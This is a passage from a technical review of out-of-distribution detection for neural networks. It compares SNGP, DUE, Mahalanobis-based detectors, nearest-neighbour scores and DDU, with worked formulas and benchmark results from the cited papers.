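For example, if the estimated norm is 12 and the cap c is 6, the method halves the weights. Activation functions such as ReLU never increase distances, so a correction with one weight matrix multiplies distances by at most c.

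The proof requires a cap below 1, but Liu and colleagues used 6 for their image networks because tighter caps on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that another mechanism may therefore explain the results.

### SNGP: the Gaussian process layer

SNGP replaces the last layer with a GP that applies an RBF kernel to the features. To keep the computation manageable, it uses random Fourier features, typically 1,024 cosine waves whose random frequencies stay fixed during training. Let z(x) be the resulting list of numbers for an input x. The logit for class k is the dot product of z(x) and that class's trainable weights, so the usual training procedure works with little change.

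In classification the distribution over the weights is not normal, so SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights whose spread depends on how sharply the objective curves there. For class k, the covariance matrix of the weights is

C = (I + sum over i of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) z(xᵢ) z(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives class k for training input xᵢ. The sum takes one pass through the training data, in the last round of training. The variance of the logit for a new input x\* is z(x\*)ᵀ C z(x\*).

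The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) has no counterpart in the regression formula. It is largest when the model is unsure about a training example and nearly zero when the model is confident. If n training inputs are identical, each has probability p, and z has length 1, the variance at their location is

1 / (1 + n p(1 − p))

The variance is 1 at a location with no training data nearby. With 1,000 training inputs nearby, it falls to 0.011 if p = 0.9 but only to 0.50 if p = 0.999, a reduction that eleven inputs at p = 0.9 would match. The variance therefore depends on how hard the nearby training examples were as well as how many there were, so a region with many easy examples can look less familiar than one with a few difficult ones.

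This problem was smaller in the 2020 experiments, where Liu and colleagues started from 0.001 times the identity matrix instead of I. With 0.001 in place of the 1 in the formula, 1,000 inputs at p = 0.999 leave a variance of about 1, while a location without data has a variance of 1,000. The two are then easy to tell apart, although difficult training examples still count for more than easy ones.

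SNGP's last step is to combine the logits and their variances into class probabilities. The 2020 version draws ten random sets of logits and averages their softmax probabilities, which does not require running the network again. The 2022 version divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. When v is 1, a logit of 4 in a two-class problem becomes 3.4, and confidence drops only from 98.2% to 96.7%. Far from the data, confidence should fall mainly because the logits return towards zero, like the mean of an exact GP. The 2022 version also fits a scale for the variance on held-out familiar data, which mainly affects calibration.

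### DUE: inducing points instead of random waves

van Amersfoort and colleagues keep the residual blocks and spectral normalization in their own method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), but use inducing points for the GP. They want to avoid the tendency of random Fourier features to become too certain far from the data as the training set grows. In a one-dimensional regression test, they left a gap in the training data and compared the two approaches. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. With a million, it was about as certain there as on the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar at both sizes.

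DUE places its inducing points among the features, starting from the centres of clusters in the features of 1,000 training images. On CIFAR-10 it needs only ten points, and using 1,000 did not improve its accuracy. A round of training took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the ordinary network. Ten points can probably represent 50,000 images only because the network has already placed images of the same class close together. So even with spectral normalization, the features are far from preserving the distances between images.

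Unlike SNGP, DUE applies the cap to batch normalization, a common kind of layer that rescales features using their average and spread. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks. They set DUE's cap to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

The DUE paper tested how well several methods could tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both SNGP and DUQ, 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at classifying CIFAR-10 images, at 95.6% against 96.2%.

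To test whether the constraints matter, van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained two older deep kernel models with and without them. With the constraints, one model's score rose from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959, and the other's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained versions used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. The change of network could explain much of the improvement, so the comparison does not show how much spectral normalization contributed.

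DUE also works for regression. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on a dataset of about 750 cases derived from the Infant Health and Development Program. The task is to predict how much a treatment would help each individual. A reliable prediction requires data on similar people who received the treatment and similar people who did not, so the model should refer a case to an expert when either group is missing. The researchers let each model refer the 10% of cases it was most uncertain about, then measured the error on the rest.

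| Method | Error after referring 10% at random | Error after referring the 10% most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.14 | 0.76 |

DUE started with better predictions than the ensemble, and its uncertainty was also better at identifying bad ones, cutting the error by 47% compared with 33% for the ensemble. The advantage was smaller on a harder version with a covariate shift, where each model referred half of the cases. DUE's error fell from 1.63 to 1.05 and the ensemble's from 1.74 to 1.19.

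Other researchers kept spectral normalization but replaced the GP. Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, for example, fits a density to the features after training.

### SNGP's results on images

Liu and colleagues first tested SNGP using a 12-layer residual network and two classes of 500 points each on a plane. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain near the decision boundary but confident far from the data. SNGP's uncertainty rose with distance from the data, much as an exact GP's did. With the GP layer but no spectral normalization, uncertainty still depended strongly on the decision boundary. This is the clearest evidence that both parts of SNGP are necessary, though straight-line distance already has an obvious meaning on a plane.

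They then trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the networks could flag house numbers (far OOD) and pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes (near OOD). The 2020 paper reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. AUPR summarises precision across all levels of recall, and unlike AUROC it depends on the share of test inputs that are unfamiliar. The 2022 paper reports AUROC for a repeat of the experiment. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

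| Method | House numbers, AUPR (2020) | CIFAR-100, AUPR (2020) | Milliseconds per image (2020) | House numbers, AUROC (2022) | CIFAR-100, AUROC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
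| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 | 0.947 | 0.914 |

The 2020 results support the case for preserving distance. SNGP beat the ensemble on both kinds of unfamiliar image in about a sixth of the time, and it did better with both of its parts than with either alone. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.9%, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network and 96.6% for the ensemble.

The 2022 results are less favourable. The GP layer still helped, but spectral normalization gave no improvement on either test, whether added to the GP layer or to the ordinary network. The ensemble also did better than SNGP on CIFAR-100, the harder test.

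The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the papers also used different scores to flag inputs. The main 2022 results use the maximum softmax probability. The 2020 paper used the Dempster–Shafer score, K / (K + sum of e^logit over the K classes), which is high when all the logits are low. With ten classes, it is 0.5 if every logit is 0 and about 0.0005 if one logit is 10 and the rest are 0. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

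The change of score does not explain why the benefit of spectral normalization disappeared. The 2022 paper also reports house-number results for the Dempster–Shafer score, with an AUROC of 0.984 for the GP layer alone and 0.982 with spectral normalization added. The ordinary network scored 0.954, so its very low AUPR of 0.781 in 2020 may be partly due to how Liu and colleagues trained or tested it.

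Spectral normalization may have helped slightly in other tests. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, adding it to the GP layer raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.846, but results varied by about 0.02 between runs.

SNGP also improved calibration. On distorted ImageNet images, Liu and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.103 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.045 for SNGP and 0.047 for an ensemble. The GP layer alone achieved 0.049, so it accounted for most of this improvement too. They did not test SNGP on new classes for ImageNet.

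### Results on text and DNA

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. It contains requests in 150 categories and another 1,500 requests that fit none of them. The researchers adapted BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, to recognise the 150 categories, and measured how well it flagged the requests outside them.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on known requests | Milliseconds per sentence |
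|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 | 96.5% | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 95.4% | 17.4 |
| GP layer only | 0.941 | 95.9% | 18.9 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.969 | 96.6% | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 97.5% | 84.5 |

Both parts of SNGP helped here, and together they matched the ensemble in about a fifth of the time. But Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only to one layer near the output, with a cap of 0.95. They left BERT's main layers alone because they judged that BERT had already learned to preserve distances between sentences when it was originally trained to fill in missing words. They warned that further constraints could make it less accurate. The result is good evidence for a GP layer on top of suitable features, but it does not show that a whole network needs distance-preserving training.

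The 2022 paper adds a test on bacterial DNA. The network learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and had to flag sequences from 60 classes that scientists discovered later. The task is realistic because 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes. The AUROC was 0.640 for the ordinary network, 0.658 with spectral normalization alone, 0.654 with the GP layer alone, 0.672 for SNGP and 0.671 for an ensemble of five. Spectral normalization helped as much as the GP layer, but the proof does not explain this gain, because this network had no residual blocks and the cap was 10.

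### Combining SNGP with other methods

Ensembles and SNGP address different weaknesses. The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, while a single SNGP model can't show that another equally good network would have learned different features. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments, an ensemble of ten SNGP models reached an AUROC of 0.967 on house numbers and 0.920 on CIFAR-100, outperforming both a single SNGP model and an ordinary ensemble. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when resources allow.

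They also combined SNGP with AugMix, which trains a network on altered copies of each image. The network learns which changes don't affect what an image shows, which is another way to make feature distances meaningful. AugMix gives no guarantee for images unlike the training data, whereas the bounds for residual blocks would cover every input. On house numbers, AugMix raised the AUROC of the GP layer alone from 0.964 to 0.978, and that of SNGP from 0.960 to 0.976. Here too, spectral normalization did not improve the results.

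## The case for measuring distance in an already trained network

Spectral normalization gave SNGP no clear benefit in Liu and colleagues' later CIFAR-10 tests, and on text they left most of BERT unconstrained. Both facts fit the view that the main fault lies in the softmax layer, which doesn't measure how far the features are from the training data. The reasoning is that a network has to learn a lot about what is in a picture to tell ten or a thousand classes apart, so a picture of something else will usually get features unlike those of any known class. A simple density or distance, fitted to the features after training, should then be enough to correct the softmax layer's fault.

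Researchers call a detector of this kind post-hoc. Fitting one usually takes a single pass through the training data. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the network's accuracy cannot fall. Müller and Hein (2025) add in *Mahalanobis++* that the best results often come from networks pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private, and that few users could retrain such a network with extra constraints.

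### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known post-hoc detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It models the features of each class as a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian. Every class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how far the features spread in each direction. The basic version works like this:

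1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the feature vector f(x) of each one.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from each feature vector, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences, pooled over all classes.
4. For a new input x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
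5. Take the smallest of these distances as the score, and flag the input if the score is above a threshold.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ converts distances into units of the data's own spread. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in a straight line. After scaling, the squared distance is 2²/4 = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The first is therefore one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary for this class, while the second is four standard deviations away.

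Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by linking it to softmax. If each class's features follow a normal distribution and all classes share a covariance matrix, then the correct class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. They conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier might follow such distributions. This inference is weak because other distributions lead to the same form. Their experimental evidence is better, since assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer on three datasets.

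Accurate classification shows that the class means are in sensible places, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the clusters around them. A later statistical test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) rejected the normal distribution for the features of every class. The detector can still work if the errors in the normal model don't change how inputs are ranked, and several later versions try to fix cases where they do.

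The method also makes it easy to add a class after training. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean, update the shared covariance, and leave the network as it is.

### The extra steps in the original version

Lee and colleagues made two additions to the basic version. The first was input perturbation, in which the detector changes each pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, then scores the altered image. They found that this widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The second was to compute a score at several layers of the network, since earlier layers keep details that the last one discards, and to add the scores with a separate weight for each layer.

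They tested each step on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The last column gives the FPR@95.

| Detector | AUROC | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, basic version | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With input perturbation | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

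The basic version beat softmax but still accepted almost half of the house numbers. Most of the improvement came from the extra steps, which needed tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the perturbation size and layer weights on validation images that included examples from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test, although in real use nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

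They therefore also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are familiar images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The share of house numbers accepted as familiar rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. Softmax did worse in both cases, but these increases show how much the published performance depended on having the right examples to tune on.

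Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that the best layer weights changed with the unfamiliar dataset used for tuning. The best weights emphasised early layers for some medical datasets and later layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet led to different weights.

PRISM, the detector developed by Krumpl and colleagues, has no layer weights to tune. It scales each layer's feature vector to the same length, joins these vectors into one, and finds the directions in which the joined training vectors vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. That squared length can reveal an input with a combination of features absent from the training data. PRISM needs only familiar data, and Krumpl and colleagues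 used the same settings for everyday photographs, medical images and industrial inspection.

Most other researchers dropped both extra steps and went back to measuring a single distance on the final features. They then tried to explain why that score works so well on some networks and so badly on others.

### Why directions with little variation dominate the score

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, break the score into separate directions. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training features along direction i, and let aᵢ be the squared deviation of a new input from the class mean along that direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

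a₁/λ₁ + a₂/λ₂ + … + a_d/λ_d

where d is the number of features. A deviation counts for more when the variance is small. In the two-dimensional example, one unit of squared deviation adds 0.25 to the score horizontally and 4 vertically, which is 16 times as much.

For familiar inputs, aᵢ equals λᵢ on average, so each direction adds about 1 to the score regardless of its variance. Trained networks tend to have a few directions with large variance and many with small variance, so most of a familiar input's score comes from the small-variance directions. If an unfamiliar input deviates by a similar amount in every direction, nearly all of its score comes from them.

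Mahalanobis distance measures deviation in each direction relative to how much familiar inputs vary there, so it can flag an unusual input from a small shift in a direction where familiar inputs barely vary. But it gives every direction equal weight, so variation in the uninformative directions can hide the shift. Suppose there are 1,000 directions and the features are normally distributed. The squared distance for familiar inputs then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose also that a group of unfamiliar inputs is centred three standard deviations from the class mean in each of five directions and looks ordinary in the other 995. Their squared distance averages 1,045, so the two groups overlap heavily and the AUROC is only about 0.76. A detector that used just the five relevant directions would have an AUROC above 0.99.

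*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class means than the CIFAR-100 images were. The two groups looked the same in the remaining directions, and the score that combined all directions had an AUROC of only 0.750.

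Dropping the low-variance directions does not help in every network. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score on a range of large pretrained vision networks, using only the highest-variance directions or only the lowest. For some networks, a few high-variance directions gave close to the best result, while for others it took most of the directions. For one vision transformer, the best result came mainly from the low-variance directions, which were noise in Ren and colleagues' network.

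### Relative Mahalanobis

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction that avoids choosing how many directions to keep. They fit one more Gaussian, the background model, to all the training features, ignoring class labels. For each class, they subtract the squared distance under the background model from the squared distance to the class mean. The score is the smallest of these differences, so it is high when no class fits the features better than the background model does.

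Suppose the background model is also centred at (0, 0) and has a horizontal variance of 9 and a vertical variance of 0.25. The class means differ only horizontally, so the horizontal variance is larger than the 4 found within a class, while the vertical variance is the same in both models.

| Point | Distance to the class mean | Distance under the background model | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
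| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The subtraction has removed the vertical direction entirely, which is right if vertical differences are just noise that all inputs share. But (0, 2) is four standard deviations out, and hardly any training input lies that far up. It was the more suspicious of the two points, and now it gets the same score as the class mean. In general, a direction counts towards the relative score only if the known classes differ along it. A network trained on cats and dogs may have a feature that is nearly constant for both animals but very different for aeroplanes, and Relative Mahalanobis would mostly ignore that feature.

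There is evidence that the distance under the background model, which Ren and colleagues subtract, can be valuable. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used this distance alone as a detector and found that it worked about as well as Lee and colleagues' class-based version. They concluded that the Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on how confidently the network can classify an input. The two results are compatible because Kamoi and Kobayashi worked mainly with far OOD inputs, which may differ from all the training data in obvious ways, and Ren and colleagues with near OOD inputs, which may differ only in the ways that known classes differ from each other.

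Ren and colleagues reported the following AUROCs. The bacterial DNA task is the one on which Liu and colleagues later tested SNGP.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Known and new bacteria | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
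| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Same, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

Relative Mahalanobis was much better than the plain version in several of these tests, but only a little better than softmax. Its advantage disappeared after the vision transformer was trained further on the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues suggest that this further training removes features that don't help separate the classes, which leaves less noise to subtract.

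The DNA results are evidence against the idea that a detector needs only good features. Early in training, when the network classified 82.2% of test sequences correctly, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.662. By the end, accuracy had risen to 85.7%, but the AUROC had fallen to 0.531, barely better than guessing. The relative Mahalanobis score's AUROC improved as accuracy rose.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix for each new input instead of subtracting a background. On near OOD tests with a small residual network, this raised the plain Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 and also improved the relative version.

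### Mahalanobis++ and the length of feature vectors

Müller and Hein began with two networks trained on ImageNet, a SwinV2 transformer that classified 87.1% of test images correctly and an older vision transformer that classified 84.5% correctly. They tested both on NINCO, a set of photographs whose makers had checked that none showed an ImageNet class. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of these unfamiliar images when it used the more accurate network and 31.3% when it used the less accurate one.

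They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, or their straight-line distance from the origin. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, nearly all vectors have about the same length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard normal numbers has an average length of 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2's feature vectors varied far more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them. The older transformer's lengths were roughly as predicted.

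This variation distorted the scores because long feature vectors got large distances and short ones got small distances, whether or not the image was familiar. An unfamiliar image with a short vector could easily pass as familiar. This also explains why the Mahalanobis detector sometimes misses images that should be easy to flag, such as plain black ones. Such uniform images produce weak responses throughout the network, and therefore short feature vectors.

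Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only a vector's direction matters. With the SwinV2 network, this reduced the share of NINCO images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Müller and Hein then repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar datasets. Mahalanobis++ reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved the result for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the same recipe as the older one, whose feature lengths needed no correction. On 17 kinds of simple synthetic image with the SwinV2 network, the plain detector failed 10 tests and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

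This result strongly supports post-hoc detection, since a single division with nothing to tune helped so many networks so much. Normalization also removed Relative Mahalanobis's advantage over the plain score. Before normalization, the relative score accepted 49.2% of NINCO images on average and the plain score accepted 53.8%. Afterwards, they accepted 43.2% and 42.9%. Varying feature lengths probably caused some of the noise that the subtraction in the relative score removed. Even the better detector still accepted more than a third of the unfamiliar images on average.

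Full normalization is not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives the full normalization used in Mahalanobis++. At β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 16 get lengths of 2 and 4, so part of the difference remains.

They choose β without any unfamiliar examples, using two measurements of the familiar features: the number of directions in which the features vary within a small neighbourhood, and how steeply the variances within classes fall from largest to smallest. Across the networks they studied, a lower product of the two was associated with better detection, so they use this product to pick β. This usually worked better than either fixed setting. However, the rule rests on a correlation among existing vision networks and could fail on a different kind of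 network.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues' detector stores every training feature vector, normalized to unit length, instead of fitting Gaussians. For a new input, it normalizes the features the same way, measures their straight-line distance to each stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

The distance to the k-th nearest training vector gives a rough estimate of density. If a ball around the new input must be large to contain k of the n training vectors, the density there is low, at about k/(nV), where V is the ball's volume. This works for clusters of any shape. Suppose a class has two groups of training features along a line, one at −3 and one at 3. Their mean is 0, so a Gaussian fitted to the class rates an input at 0 as typical, although no training data are nearby. The nearest-neighbour distance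 is 3, so the detector can flag the input.

Normalization mattered even more here than for the Mahalanobis detector. On ImageNet, it cut the rate of accepting unfamiliar images by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so two familiar images could be far apart just because both vectors were long. Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images have the longer vectors in some pretrained networks, so a detector that only flags short vectors would be unreliable.

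The main drawback is the memory needed to store a feature vector for every training image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the vectors take up about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis detector take up about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training images was enough if they also reduced k to 10. The detector then accepted 54.3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 54.7% for the full set, and the search added no measurable time. However, 1% of ImageNet is about 13 images per class, so a rare kind of familiar image might have no close neighbour in the store. Such cases would barely change an average over test sets.

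On this network the nearest-neighbour detector did far better than the Mahalanobis detector, which accepted 87.4%. Müller and Hein's larger comparison gave the opposite order, with averages of 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis. So avoiding the Gaussian assumption is not a decisive advantage. One possible reason is that straight-line distance weights every direction equally, even though a small deviation means more in some directions than in others.

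### Using the distances to all the classes

The detectors above use only the distances to the nearest class or the nearest examples. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that the distances to the other classes are informative too. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an unfamiliar image tends to be moderately far from every mean. With three classes, a familiar image might have distances of 1, 20 and 20 (a variance of 80), and an unfamiliar one 8, 14 and 14 (a variance of 8). MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score.

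Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to neural collapse, the tendency of late training to draw each class's features together around one point. In its complete form, the class means are also equally far from each other, so an image close to one mean is about equally far from all the rest. This arrangement needs nearly as many feature dimensions as there are classes: at least 999 for a thousand classes, while a common vision transformer has only 768. The difference in variance was weaker in networks with too few dimensions, although MahaVar still improved on Mahalanobis++ on average over three ImageNet networks. The extra term can't help when an unfamiliar image lands next to a class mean, because its distances then look just like those of a familiar image.

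The degree of collapse may also help researchers choose a detector. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured neural collapse in eight ways in many trained networks and compared the results with the detectors that worked best on each network. Scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model to shortlist detectors based on the eight measurements. They trained it on networks of one design and used it to shortlist detectors for networks of another, without using any unfamiliar examples from the new networks.

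The shortlists reduced the gap to the best available detector by 55–80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. But this figure is based on the best detector in each shortlist, and a user without unfamiliar examples would not know which one that was.

### DDU: separating unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones

Distance from the training data can show that an input is unfamiliar, but not that a familiar-looking input is ambiguous. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti and colleagues, therefore uses feature density to measure epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. If the density is low, the user should flag the input and disregard the class probabilities. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

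DDU draws on both views of how to make distances trustworthy. Like SNGP, it trains the network with residual connections and spectral normalization, but it has no GP layer and fits its density only after training. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, it detected unfamiliar images better than SNGP, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.940 on house numbers for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The density is a sum of Gaussians, one per class, each weighted by how common the class is. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Mukhoti and colleagues give each class its own covariance matrix, so distances are scaled separately for classes with widely spread features and compact ones. However, each matrix is estimated from less data. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, and a covariance matrix estimated from so few vectors has no inverse unless it is corrected,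 for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal. Müller and Hein report that attempts to use such models as post-hoc detectors at the scale of ImageNet have not succeeded.

Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the Gaussians that describe the features most accurately generally don't give the best-calibrated class probabilities. In their example, which uses artificial data with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the fitted Gaussians assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to an ambiguous point.

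Their main demonstration is the experiment described earlier, in which softmax entropy identified the ambiguous digits in the Dirty-MNIST dataset but was arbitrary for pictures of clothing. Feature density complemented entropy in a residual network trained with spectral normalization. The clothing had a lower density than the digits, with no overlap, while clear and ambiguous digits had similar densities.

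The result depended on the network. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections or spectral normalization, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped. A density fitted after training is limited by the features it is fitted to, and these networks had mapped some images of clothing close to the digits.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether the separation is useful in active learning, where a model repeatedly selects which unlabelled examples a person should label next. The model learns something new from labels for unfamiliar examples but little from labels for ambiguous ones. Each model started with 20 labelled digits and selected five more at a time from a pool of about 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, up to a total of 300 labels. DDU, selecting by feature density, reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. An ordinary network selecting by softmax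 entropy never got much above 50%, presumably because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

When the pool contained only clear digits, the difference was smaller. DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy and softmax entropy needed 245. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when digits were selected by disagreement among its members, but it took three times as long to train after every round of labelling.

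## The case that a classifier's features are the wrong evidence

Post-hoc detectors rely on the assumption that an unfamiliar input will have unusual features. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's training gives no grounds for this assumption. How far an input's features lie from the training features is a separate question from whether the input comes from a different source.

A network that learns to tell cats from dogs needs features that differ between them, such as the shape of the muzzle. Detecting wings or metal panels doesn't help, because no training image has them. An aeroplane's features therefore come from detectors for things like muzzles, and they may resemble a cat's, in which case a distance-based method would fail to flag the aeroplane. The method can also wrongly flag a dog of a rare breed because its features are unusual.

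### Features that fail to separate

Li and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance on its features could flag dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The network can separate cats from vehicles by recognising animals in general. The test was deliberately hard, with only three training classes and dogs that closely resemble one of them.

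Their larger experiment used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were textures, wildlife pictures and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. For each pairing of a network with an unfamiliar set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so they treated the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as a ceiling for every feature-based method. On the harder sets, even the oracle made many errors. Even with the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

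Ordinary detectors fell well short of that ceiling. To find out why, Li and colleagues combined features from familiar and unfamiliar inputs, found the directions in which they varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector its best score. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the oracle. The features held most of the necessary information, but the distance gave too much weight to irrelevant directions.

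However, choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images, and the choice didn't transfer to other datasets. In the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD made it worse on textures and wildlife. Relative Mahalanobis, which uses only familiar data, gave the vision transformers little or no improvement.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in document classifiers. Each network was trained without one document type, and the detector measured how the features shifted when parts of the network were switched off. The table compares that detector with a linear classifier that used the same measurements but learned from labelled examples of the missing type.

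| Missing document type | AUROC, detector | AUROC, with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.911 | 0.985 |
| Résumé | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Form | 0.891 | 0.967 |
| Scientific | 0.818 | 0.959 |

The detector is still useful in all four cases, and a plain Mahalanobis distance on the features scored about as well or better, from 0.862 to 0.937. In a separate test on newsgroup posts, where the missing topic was Mac hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with labelled examples reached 0.882.

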